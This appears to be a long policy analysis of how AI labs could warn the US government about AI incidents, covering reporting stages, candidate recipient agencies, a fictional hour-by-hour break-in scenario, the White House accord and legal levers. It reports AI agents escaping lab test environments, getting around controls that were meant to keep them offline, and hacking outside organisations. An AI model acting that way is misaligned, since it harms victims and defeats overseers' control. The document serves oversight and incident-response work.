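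Someone at the lab then has to decide how serious the alert is. In slides for a NIST workshop, Google describes a central hub that keeps one live document about an incident, runs the main communication channels and notifies executives. A hub like this could also send the first notice to the government. It would need permission to send that notice without waiting for executives to agree on what happened, which could take days.

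The lab also has to preserve the evidence. In the October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend running agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, which means computers the lab sets up for one job and then discards. This makes it harder for agents to coordinate, but the lab could easily discard the logs along with the computers. In November, NIST listed evidence collection as an area for future work, along with the division of responsibilities between companies that develop models and those that deploy them. It may therefore be unclear who has to keep the logs when one company runs another's model.

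Next, the warning has to reach people who can act on it. CISA's draft National Cyber Incident Response Plan (2025) divides the response to a cyberattack into four parts. Asset response helps protect the systems under attack, threat response pursues whoever is responsible, intelligence support supplies information about the threat, and affected entity response is the work the victim does itself. A report about a runaway agent could matter to all four. However, threat response would be quite different if the "attacker" was a lab's software and the lab had already switched it off.

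Officials will usually have questions after the first notice. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have labs notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency can coordinate an emergency response. The agency would then have the authority to gather enough information to investigate, and to demand better security from all relevant AI providers, including those that had no incident. The Force has no such authority, so for now a lab could stop answering officials' questions.

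Finally, someone has to decide when a warning has been resolved. According to Johnson, the October guidance calls for executives to be more involved in decisions about pausing and restarting a project, once they know the risks. The government would also need to hear about a restart, or officials could believe that the lab's tests were still paused.

### The "Report" stage of the October guidance

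The closest federal text to a procedure is "Report", the last of the guidance's five stages. It contains three of the ten practices, all voluntary: coordinate with affected parties, notify government, and share information publicly.

The heading of the second practice doesn't name an agency, although three agencies wrote the guidance and any of them could plausibly receive a warning. The NSA's press release and gHale's article, both public summaries of the guidance, don't specify an office to contact, a deadline or what a notice should contain.

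It's also unclear how early in an incident a lab should report it. The NSA's press release describes organisations that plan for, recognise, triage and contain incidents "and then report" on them. That order would be a mistake for an early warning, since containment can take days that other possible victims could use to protect themselves. But in the guidance itself, NIST, NSA and CISA write that organisations should consult and implement the practices throughout an incident, so a lab could notify the government while still containing the incident.

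Some of the earlier practices also prepare a lab for reporting. The agencies advise labs to run drills that include reporting, and to set up a way for outsiders to report incidents to them. Drills would probably help a lot, because a lab that has never called the government about an incident will lose time finding the right number and deciding who may make the call.

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". That seems a little harsh, because the guidance's reporting stage begins with the affected parties. But a victim can use a lab's inbound channel only if it knows which lab to contact. In July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. A single government number for victims would have helped more than a separate channel at each lab.

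### What a first notice should contain

A first notice needs only the information that officials or victims would act on in the next few hours. A reasonable version would cover:

- who is reporting, with a phone number that someone will answer at night
- when the lab discovered the problem, and when it began if the lab knows
- whether the activity is still going on
- which model is involved, and whether anyone outside the lab can use it
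- who else the problem may affect, and whether the lab has told them
- what the lab has done so far and what help it wants

The lab should mark each answer as confirmed or provisional. Labs will be more willing to report quickly if they can correct a notice without embarrassment.

CISA's form for ordinary cyberattacks is a useful model for a lab's second or third report, but probably not for the first, because an engineer in the first hour of an incident won't know enough to fill it in. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA has added details based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Pogorelec writes that the new form should help analysts spot attacks that might be linked, which could be valuable if agents from two labs exploited the same flaw.

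In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) argues for tying reporting rules to the public purpose they serve. On that principle, the first notice should be short so that it can help limit the damage, while the later report can be long because it is meant to help others learn from the incident. A single form for both would probably arrive late or contain too little.

### Finders, coordinators and defenders

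The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, published a design for an early-warning system while President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was in force. The paper, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, divides the work among three groups. Finders, who may be a lab's own staff, government testers, contractors or independent researchers, discover that a model can do something dangerous. Coordinators collect the reports, sort them and pass them on. Defenders, such as government agencies and other AI companies, act to reduce the threat.

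In an example from FAS, a company finds that its new model can discover and exploit flaws in simulated computer systems, and it reports this to the coordinator. The coordinator passes the report to CISA, which confirms that the model can find certain flaws in older systems. CISA then arranges a contract under which the developer and infrastructure companies use the model to find those flaws, so that they can fix them before attackers exploit them.

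Under this plan, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, would coordinate the warnings. Working groups for particular risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, would support it, each under a suitable agency. A threat that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go up to the president and the National Security Council. FAS estimates that the coordinating office would cost $8 million a year at first and handle 100 to 1,000 reports. Most early reports would come from five to ten companies.

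FAS designed the system to report capabilities, whereas the Force's list mostly covers events. FAS calls incident reporting valuable but argues that capability reports can prevent the worst incidents. The three roles would still work for incidents. In the Force's plan, the labs are the finders, and the subcommittee on incident reporting and response might become the coordinator. Nobody has publicly assigned the role of defender, although the subcommittee that works with infrastructure companies could presumably reach some defenders.

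The plan also leaves out most of the people who could report under FAS's proposal. As reporters describe it, only labs would send warnings, so an independent researcher who discovered a serious jailbreak would have to persuade the lab to pass it on. FAS would let that researcher report directly to the coordinator, and would adapt whistleblower protections for people whose employers might object.

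### A fusion centre for AI threats

In July 2026, Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at GovAI who once directed the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposed a different kind of body, called the AI Threat Fusion Center. It would be a permanent office where the government and the labs exchange classified and commercially sensitive information. "Fusion" means combining what both sides know. For example, a lab may see a customer asking suspicious questions about a virus, and an intelligence agency may know who that customer is.

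Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, starts with the government forcing Anthropic on 12 June to take down its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over what the company called a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on 30 June, after the two sides reached an agreement. In her view, they lacked shared facts and a standard process, and improvised the rules. The episode also gives labs a reason to keep quiet about jailbreaks, because a company that reports one might lose its main product for 18 days.

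Hersman would therefore build firewalls to stop officials from using the information for punitive regulation or law enforcement. The centre would also stay separate from foreign intelligence collection. Labs and government would govern it together, and staff from both would work there with security clearances. Her model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together information from different agencies under a legal framework that protects Americans' data. She wants to begin with biological threats, where she sees no established way for labs and the government to share information.

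Hersman's centre would handle both information sharing and incident reporting, which NIST's workshop slides treat separately. The public descriptions of the Force's early-warning protocol mention only reporting. Labs would tell the government what went wrong, but nobody has announced what they would receive in return.

The Force's membership also makes it difficult to keep a firewall between warnings and enforcement. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and one of the Force's subcommittees deals with law enforcement. A lab that warns the Force may well be warning officials who can punish the lab. But FAS suggests that the commission could promise not to bring competition cases over safety-related information sharing, and Ferguson is well placed to arrange that.

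### Who should receive the warning?

Officials could send warnings to an existing body or create a new one. The table compares six candidates. The judgements in it about relations and objections are partly inference, because no agency has argued publicly for the role.

| Recipient | Access to classified information | Relations with labs | Power to act | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | Full | A customer of several labs; Michael works there | Can defend military networks, but has little authority over civilian companies | It may want to use the dangerous capability that a lab is reporting |
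| Director of National Intelligence | Full | Clayton chairs the Force and co-leads its work on the accord | Coordinates the intelligence agencies, but can't give labs orders | Reports could bring data about Americans into an intelligence office |
| CAISSI | Probably less than the intelligence agencies | Probably the closest, through model testing | Can test models and give advice, but can't compel labs | It is a standards body, with no known round-the-clock emergency desk |
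| NSA | Full | Has a Super Intelligence Security Center and partnerships with industry | Can offer technical help and foreign intelligence | Labs and their customers may distrust a surveillance agency |
| CISA | Some | Works with many private companies, though fewer AI labs | Can help victims and warn other companies | It specialises in cyberattacks, so biological findings fit poorly |
| A new fusion centre | Full, if the government builds it that way | Labs would help to govern it | Depends on what Congress or the president gives it | It doesn't exist yet |

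CISA looks like the best first recipient for a warning about a break-in that is still going on, because the urgent task is helping the victim and CISA already does that work. Civilian federal agencies also have to notify CISA of security incidents, including those on systems that contractors run for them, according to its *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*. If an agent broke into a department's computers, CISA could match the lab's report with the department's.

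CISA would be a weaker choice for some other warnings. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the NSA would probably know more about the thief. CAISSI's staff should be better at judging whether a new jailbreak would also work on other companies' models. FAS noted that CAISSI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, had the advantage of belonging to NIST. NIST isn't a regulator, so companies might worry less about reporting to it.

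FAS preferred the Bureau of Industry and Security, mainly because the bureau was already receiving reports from labs under Biden's order. Trump has since revoked that order, which removes much of the argument for choosing the bureau. The bureau also enforces export controls, which could make labs nervous.

A sensible compromise would be one phone number with a duty officer who can forward a warning to any of these agencies. Labs wouldn't have to work out which department was responsible, and the departments could settle that later. A fusion centre might eventually take over this role. Hersman warns that ideal solutions requiring complex negotiations and new authorities could come too late, and she accepts stopgaps.

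### Secure channels, trade secrets and dangerous details

A lab should give the first notice by ordinary phone call, followed by an encrypted message, rather than through a classified system. The engineer who discovers a problem at night may have no security clearance, and Hersman expects that labs will continue to have few cleared people, all of them US citizens. Email is risky if an agent may have got into the lab's own network, as OpenAI's agents did on 5 July, so the lab and the government should agree on a separate channel in advance.

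Classification can also keep the government's advice from getting back to the lab. If an agency combines a lab's report with secret intelligence, the result may be classified, and the lab's security team may not be able to read advice about its own incident. Hersman proposes "tear lines", where the agency writes a less secret version of the document that it can separate from the rest and give to more people.

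A lab will also worry about its trade secrets, because the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, with some exceptions. FAS wants the coordinator to set out in advance which parts of a report are exempt from disclosure. Under Hersman's proposal, labs could share suspicious patterns of behaviour, high-risk prompts and outputs, and findings about what a model can do, but not identifiable user logs or proprietary information. That works for many warnings, but after a theft of model weights, investigators may need to know exactly how the lab stored them, which the lab would almost certainly call proprietary.

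Some details in a warning could help attackers. A working jailbreak is short text that anyone can copy, and a report about an unpatched flaw is close to instructions for exploiting it. The lab could put these details in a separate annex for a few named people and send everyone else a general description. Another lab probably needs the text of a jailbreak to check its own models, but an agency warning a bank usually doesn't.

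Hersman points out that under export controls, a lab may face civil or criminal penalties for transmitting controlled findings, for example about weapons, so staying silent can be legally safer. A designated recipient with clear rules would reduce the risk, but she thinks some of the restrictions may need a change in the law. Competition law can also discourage labs from warning one another. She proposes that the centre pool anonymised data so that the companies don't exchange it directly.

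### An example, hour by hour

The following example is fictional, and neither the Force nor any agency has set the deadlines in it. The example assumes the government has a duty officer like the one described above.

At 09:00 on a Tuesday, an engineer at a lab reads an alert that a test agent, which was supposed to attack a practice server, has logged in to a payroll company's real server. The guidance lists collecting evidence before shutting an agent down, but here the lab should cut the connection first because the agent is inside someone else's computer. The lab cuts the connection at 09:10 and starts copying the logs. At 09:30, it phones the payroll company's security team.

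After one hour, at 10:00 on Tuesday, the lab knows which agent was involved, which server it entered and that the connection is closed. The lab doesn't know when the agent got in, what it read, whether it left anything behind or whether other agents have done the same thing. It has paused all similar tests. It phones the duty officer and sends a first notice with these facts and the open questions. An engineer suspects a faulty network setting, and the lab marks this as a guess in the notice. The duty officer asks CISA to offer the payroll company help.

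The lab sends its 24-hour update at 09:00 on Wednesday. The logs show that the agent entered the server at 02:40 on Tuesday, six hours and 20 minutes before the lab detected it. The agent used a password that someone had left in public code, and it opened about 300 payroll records. On Tuesday evening the lab also found that a second agent had entered a server at a hospital supplier, and it phoned that company and the duty officer straight away. The update gives the corrected timeline and the number of records. It also lists the network addresses and account names that the agents used, so that the victims can search their own systems for them. The lab adds that it has found no sign that the agents left anything behind. In a restricted annex it describes the gap in its test network, and the government sends the other labs a version without company names so that they can check for the same gap.

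*After 72 hours, at 09:00 on Friday,* the lab has searched a month of test records and found no third victim. It has also learned that Wednesday's update was wrong on one point, because the first agent had created a spare account on the payroll server. The company deleted the account on Thursday after a call from the lab. Friday's report corrects the mistake, describes the agents' techniques in CISA's format, and confirms that the faulty network setting was the cause. It includes the test instructions and the relevant parts of the logs, but not the contents of the payroll records.

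The case stays open while the payroll company finishes checking whether anyone else used the spare account and the lab tests its repaired network. The lab's executives keep the paused tests on hold until both are done, and tell the duty officer before restarting them. The lab publishes its account of the incident once the victims have secured their servers, which may take several weeks.

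## How does the plan relate to what labs have already promised?

The early-warning protocol would require labs to tell the government when something goes wrong, which the White House accord doesn't seem to do. The companies that signed the accord agreed to monitor their models and let outsiders check the monitoring, but no detailed account of the text mentions a promise to report problems to the government. Some labs had made narrower reporting promises earlier, but these were mostly about what a new model can do, and much less about breaches, hacks or jailbreaks.

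### The accord's four commitments

Trump published the accord on Truth Social, his social network, on 29 September 2026. The text fills one page, and the signatures fill another. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits that companies should set up if they train and deploy frontier models:

1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
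2. *An internal team.* This team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. *Outside assessment.* An independent auditor or evaluator judges whether the controls are working.
4. *Board oversight.* An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both the internal and external auditors. It also has to ensure that the company fixes any problems.

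Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, which draws on a White House statement, adds that the internal team should be "empowered" but doesn't list the team's powers. The most useful power would probably be to stop a test without asking the people running it.

Several of these practices aren't new. Deutscher notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) that the top labs already had internal controls, which don't always work. For instance, the model behind the Hugging Face breach got around OpenAI's mechanism for keeping its models off the internet. The accord's main contribution is therefore checking whether the controls work, since a lab that believes they do has little reason to look for failures.

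It's less clear how firmly the companies committed themselves. Mascellino's summary uses "should", and Deutscher calls the four points recommendations. Open Magazine, following the White House, writes that the companies "committed" to them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the four-point plan by a firmer-sounding name, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

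Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Attendees disagreed about how much they had settled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

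### Who signed

The six signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), gives the same list as Mascellino, Basu and Duball. Five companies sent their chief executives, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI.

Six companies took part, though some reports put the number at seven. Seven would be the correct number of signatures, because Trump signed too. Reports of the December meeting list SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX.

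Microsoft and Amazon are the most notable companies that did not sign the accord. Both develop their own models and signed earlier White House pledges in 2023. If the Force offered the protocol only to the accord's signatories, it would not cover a theft of model weights from either company. The reports of Michael's assignment refer to AI labs in general, so he may have a wider group in mind. Nvidia did sign, but it is mainly a chip company and would probably have fewer incidents of its own to report.

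### Does the accord include a promise to warn the government?

Suppose a lab's monitoring shows that an agent has broken into another company. Under the accord, the people who run the controls would report this to the board committee. The internal team would check whether the lab had fixed the problem, and the outside auditor might later examine why the controls failed. All of this could happen without anyone telling the federal government, or even the company that was broken into.

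The Force has nevertheless described the accord as a memorandum of understanding that created obligations. That may be fair for the four layers, but the accord doesn't oblige the companies to notify the government, because it contains no such commitment.

The companies' agreement to fix the problems they find could be read to include telling the victims of a break-in, since a lab can hardly fix one without telling them. The argument for telling the government is much weaker, because the government often has nothing to repair. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set "standards and best practices", and those meetings could produce a reporting standard. That would be a later agreement, though, and the Force's leaders were already complaining about late notice ten days after the signing.

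A fuller commitment might resemble the rules for financial auditors. Under US securities law, an auditor who finds a serious illegal act at a listed company has to tell the board. If the board fails to act and the auditor formally reports that failure, the company has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the company doesn't, the auditor has to send the report to the SEC, whether or not it resigns. The AI auditors under the accord have no known duty of this kind, so a serious finding can go no further than the board.

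Internal warnings can also be stopped at a much lower level. Basu recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from the controls team, which the accord includes, would make such warnings harder to dismiss. So would a rule letting the team contact the government without an executive's approval, but the accord has no such rule.

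Even without a promise to notify, the accord could lead to earlier warnings by shortening the detection delay, which was usually the longer of the two delays in this year's incidents. It requires the internal team, and then an outsider, to check that "monitoring and detection" work.

The accord and the protocol would therefore work best together. An auditor could test whether a lab's monitoring finds planted incidents and whether the lab then sends a notice in time. Searches up to 6 December 2026 found no sign that the Force has asked auditors to do this.

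### Testing before release

The government can already learn about new models through voluntary pre-release testing under the executive order of 2 June 2026. The scheme took shape in early August, when officials met the main AI companies at the White House.

According to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a post on Goryachev's personal blog (2026), the framework lets a company submit an advanced model for government testing up to 30 days before release. It also includes confidentiality protections, a role for "trusted partners" and a classified threshold. The threshold presumably determines which models are powerful enough to qualify. If so, an outsider can't tell whether a particular model should have gone through testing.

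The rest of the framework is also hard to examine. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller labs are unhappy about the secrecy. They have good reason to be, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia could ask officials what the rules meant at the August meeting, while a company that wasn't invited has to guess what the government will expect of its next model.

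Testing before release differs from an early warning mainly in timing. Suppose a lab plans to release a model on 1 November. Government testers would get it on 2 October at the earliest, and since 30 days is a maximum, they might get it only a week before the release. If the model broke out of the lab's own test environment in August, the testing scheme wouldn't require the lab to report it. Several of this year's worst incidents happened during labs' own tests, so the scheme wouldn't have required labs to report those either. It also wouldn't cover a jailbreak a user discovered in December, or a theft of the weights at any time.

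But testing can find problems that a lab doesn't know about and so can't report under an early-warning protocol, such as what the UK AI Security Institute found in its July test of Claude Mythos 5. Testing also helps officials prepare for later incidents. If a lab reports that someone has stolen a model's weights, officials who have already tested that model will have some idea of what the thief can do with it.

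### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Labs first promised to share this kind of information in July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden. Among other things, they agreed to tell governments and one another about attempts to circumvent safeguards, which is close to a promise to report jailbreaks. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), 15 companies had made the pledges by the end of 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024.

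Biden's executive order of October 2023 built on the pledges, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The companies did more to share information with one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and in 2025 its members signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries agreed to publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities a lab would consider too dangerous without further safeguards. Some details would be too sensitive to publish, and the companies agreed to share these with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". Most of the leading labs did publish frameworks. The promise to share sensitive details had no deadline, and outsiders can't easily check whether anyone kept it.

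### What labs' own frameworks promise

The labs' most specific promises are in their safety frameworks. Under Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which has the firmest wording, the company "will notify" a relevant US government entity if a model needs stronger protections than those of the company's second safety level, then the standard for most of its models. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a higher threshold and softer wording. The company would "aim to share" information if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

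xAI's draft of February 2025 is the closest to an early-warning promise. If the company learned of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event, including loss of control over a model, it "would immediately notify" law enforcement. But the draft lists this among steps that the company would "potentially" take, which weakens it considerably. The frameworks that OpenAI and Meta published in 2025 don't appear to include a comparable promise.

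The table lists these promises alongside the other voluntary arrangements. Labs revise their frameworks often, so the entries for individual companies apply only to the versions listed.

| Promise | Event | Recipient | Deadline | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | Attempts to circumvent safeguards, among other subjects | Governments, other companies, civil society and academics | None | "Commit to sharing" |
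| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Details too sensitive to publish | Trusted actors, including home governments | None | "Should", "as appropriate" |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A model needs stronger protections than the second safety level | A relevant US government entity | None | "Will notify" |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material public risk | Appropriate government authorities | None | "Aim to share" |
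| xAI draft, February 2025 | Imminent threat of a significantly harmful event | Law enforcement | "Immediately" | "Would", as a potential step |
| Testing under the June 2026 order | A planned release of an advanced model | Government testers | Up to 30 days before release | Voluntary |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No known promise to notify | None outside the company and its auditor | None | None |

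Only xAI's draft both covers harmful events and requires quick action. The promises from Anthropic and Google DeepMind concern what a model can do, so a lab could keep both without reporting a hack. Anthropic's promise, for example, wouldn't have required it to tell the State Department about the visa applications.

The Force's list has the opposite gap, since it doesn't mention capabilities. Michael could close much of that gap by copying Anthropic's "will notify" wording into the protocol and adding a deadline. Anthropic would have little reason to object to wording it already uses.

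All these promises are voluntary, but the difference between "will" and "aim to" still affects what an outsider can check. If a company wrote that it would notify the government and didn't, it broke its word, whereas a company that only aimed to share information can always say it decided the moment wasn't right.

### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment, which here means model behavior that developers didn't intend. The framework sorts incidents by severity and sets out what the company will publish. OpenAI released six reports that month, the first under the framework.

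OpenAI's severity levels are more useful to Michael than a general promise to be open, because he needs such levels for the protocol and the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA doesn't provide any. He could attach a deadline to each level, perhaps an hour for the most serious incidents and a monthly batch for the least serious. He would first have to check that the levels suit other companies, and that two people given the same incident would usually assign it the same level.

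Publication can't replace a warning, however. A company usually needs time to investigate before it publishes, and it has to leave out details that would help an attacker. It could give the government an unfinished account that includes those details. Reports on misalignment would also leave out some events the Force wants to hear about, such as an outsider stealing a model's weights, because the model hasn't misbehaved.

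OpenAI also decides for itself how severe each incident was. A company can misjudge severity in good faith, as Anthropic did in its first account of its break-ins. Under a system with severity levels, that mistake might have put the incidents in a lower category, so officials might have heard about them later or not at all.

### Should the labs write the reporting standard?

The labs were already discussing a standards body of their own before Trump invited them to sign anything. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by mid-September.

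The body they discussed would test advanced models before deployment. Collecting incident reports would be an extra job, although FINRA itself collects similar reports. Brokerage firms must tell it about certain events, such as a finding that they broke securities law, within 30 calendar days of when they knew or should have known about them.

Thirty days is far too long for an agent that is still inside someone's network, but FINRA's "should have known" wording is worth copying. If a deadline starts only when a lab discovers an incident, a lab with poor monitoring gets more time than a careful one. Under FINRA's wording, the deadline can start when a competent company would have noticed. In OpenAI's case, officials could have argued that it started on 5 July, the day of the server takeover, or even in late May, when the first warning signs appeared.

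There are good reasons to let labs draft much of the standard. Their engineers know which logs exist, what someone can establish in the first hour and which alerts are usually false. A standard written without them might ask for information that nobody has. Labs can also revise a standard faster than a federal agency can revise a regulation, which helps when models change every few months. Some private work already exists, and Deutscher mentions a framework for AI safety audits from AIUC, a startup that consulted several AI companies and more than 250 executives from Fortune 500 firms.

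The main argument against letting labs set the trigger for reporting is that they would be deciding how often to report embarrassing news about themselves, so they would have an obvious reason to set it high. They might also do so in good faith, because people who see minor incidents every day may come to regard them as normal.

Organizations harmed by incidents, such as Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police, would also have no say. Smaller labs could end up following a standard that their largest competitors wrote. Having to staff an emergency desk around the clock would cost OpenAI very little but could be a serious expense for a company with 40 employees.

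FINRA is a weaker precedent for pure self-regulation than it appears, because the SEC supervises it and has to approve most of its rules, and the law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join. The AI companies have no equivalent supervisor, and membership of their body would presumably be voluntary unless Congress required it.

At least one lab has asked for more than self-regulation. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework to govern the most capable AI systems. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision. The accord allows for its measures to become laws or regulations later, so the companies' first version of a reporting standard could last a long time if Congress copied it.

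The labs should probably design the form and the technical categories, while the government sets the trigger and the deadlines after hearing from victims and smaller companies. The government should also publish the result. The pre-release testing rules may need some secrecy, because a published threshold could reveal what officials know about cyberattacks. Publishing a rule on when to make a phone call carries much less of that risk.

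## Is reporting compulsory, and what would make a lab comply?

Officials have told AI companies that they must report incidents, but no official has publicly named a law that requires a lab to warn the Super Intelligence Force. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta wrote that companies still decide how, when and what to report. The government could put heavy pressure on a lab that refused to report, but mostly with powers that Congress created for other purposes.

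### From "not optional" to a promise of leniency

On 9 October, the day Anthropic reported its incidents, the Force's leaders said that notification was "not optional" and called it "a critical national security obligation". They expected every company to report immediately, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and repair any damage. Curi and colleagues wrote that the administration's approach had until then been voluntary, "at least in name". They added that the leaders hadn't explained how they would punish a company that failed to report. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

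Six days later, the Force held its first official meeting and reportedly discussed no new laws or rules. That would be odd if the leaders believed they had just created a duty to report, because someone would normally have to put that duty in writing.

Emil Michael made the first specific threat in an interview published by 19 October. He vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. "Cooperate" could mean much more than reporting incidents, so a lab can't tell whether one late report would trigger the controls.

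By 4 November, Michael sounded more like he was trying to head off regulation. He told a technology conference in California that "in the next week or two" the Force would set out all the laws and rules that apply to American AI labs (Bensinger, 2026, *Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). He wanted a framework that would give the public confidence in the companies. The alternative, he said, was "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry". The list would show which reporting duties officials think already exist, but it is unclear whether the Force has published it.

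*White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Force's officials then used the meeting on 12 November to urge agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report critical incidents. The officials argued that older standards for acting against companies after a cyber incident may discourage companies from sharing information. Eastland's source was an administration official who asked not to be named.

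Eastland calls this a turnaround, from a stick to a carrot. It's less of a reversal than it looks, since a government can demand reports and also be lenient with companies that make them, as many self-reporting schemes do. But the Force hasn't published either the demand or the leniency as a rule that labs could rely on.

### Who would get the leniency?

Accounts of the November advice disagree about whom it would protect. Eastland writes that it was for AI companies. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) describes options for critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push, Tariff Extensions* (2026) summarises a newsletter on the advice from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. In that summary, the leniency is for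 companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, if they voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith.

These differences would have mattered in July. Under the think tank's version, Hugging Face would qualify as the victim of an attack, but OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, probably wouldn't. Under Reuters' version, perhaps neither would, because the government doesn't list AI as its own critical infrastructure sector. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, covered a report in August that recommends adding AI as a sector, with CISA as the lead agency. Two of the three accounts are about victims, so a lab's lawyers would be wise to assume that the advice doesn't cover an attack by the lab's own agent.

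The word "voluntarily" could also give an agency grounds to refuse leniency to a lab that reports. If reporting is compulsory, as the Force's leaders said in October, the lab isn't reporting voluntarily. Michael could fix this with one sentence in the protocol.

It's also unclear what happens after the 12 months. Federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil penalty. If the advice is only to wait, an agency could fine a lab in 2028 for an incident the lab reported in December 2026. A permanent promise covering every report made during those 12 months would protect labs far more.

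Even a generous version would leave a lab exposed to state officials and to lawsuits from victims, because the Force was advising federal agencies.

### Where a legal duty could come from

Since the White House accord contains no known promise to notify the government, a binding duty would have to come from somewhere else.

An executive order alone wouldn't make reporting compulsory. The president can give orders to federal agencies, but he needs a power from the Constitution or Congress to command a private company. An order can still put a lot of pressure on labs. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the pre-release testing framework that followed the June order a "de facto" licensing system. The label fits if labs believe they can't safely release a model without taking part. Early warnings could become compulsory in the same informal way.

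The closest precedent for compulsory reporting is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from companies about the industries that national defence depends on. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime. President Biden used the law in 2023 to require reports on powerful models. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports under the same law, but these would come too late to serve as early warnings. A new order could require incident reports within hours, though labs could argue in court that Congress wrote the law for surveys of industry, not urgent incident reports. Congress also has to renew the law from time to time.

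**Export controls.** Michael's threat is serious because the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence by sending it a letter, without consulting the public first. In April 2025 Nvidia received such a letter requiring a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and it took a charge of about $4.5 billion. A similar letter could stop a lab from sending model weights to data centres abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States can also count as an export. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government approved 219 people for H-1B visas, for skilled foreign workers, at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026.

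The Commerce Department could make incident reporting a condition of the licence. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court challenges, so a lab would have few ways to contest the condition. Michael works at the Pentagon and would need the Commerce Department's help, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attended the November meeting, according to Eastland.

Labs may still doubt that the government would cut off a leading lab's foreign business. The same statement that demanded immediate reports promised that America would lead the world in AI, and a cutoff would work against that. The threat is probably credible for a lab that hid a serious break-in, but much less so for one that filed some visa forms a few days late.

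An agency can write a reporting duty into a contract and stop buying from a lab that breaks it. The administration has already used its buying power against a lab, though not over reporting. In February Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop restrictions on some military uses. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for organisations in hostile countries. Anthropic sued and said the government had put hundreds of millions of dollars of the company's revenue at risk.

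Rahman also reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, or about 1.2% of that, so losing a single contract wouldn't force a large lab to report. The supply-chain label could cost more, since other government contractors may avoid a company that has it.

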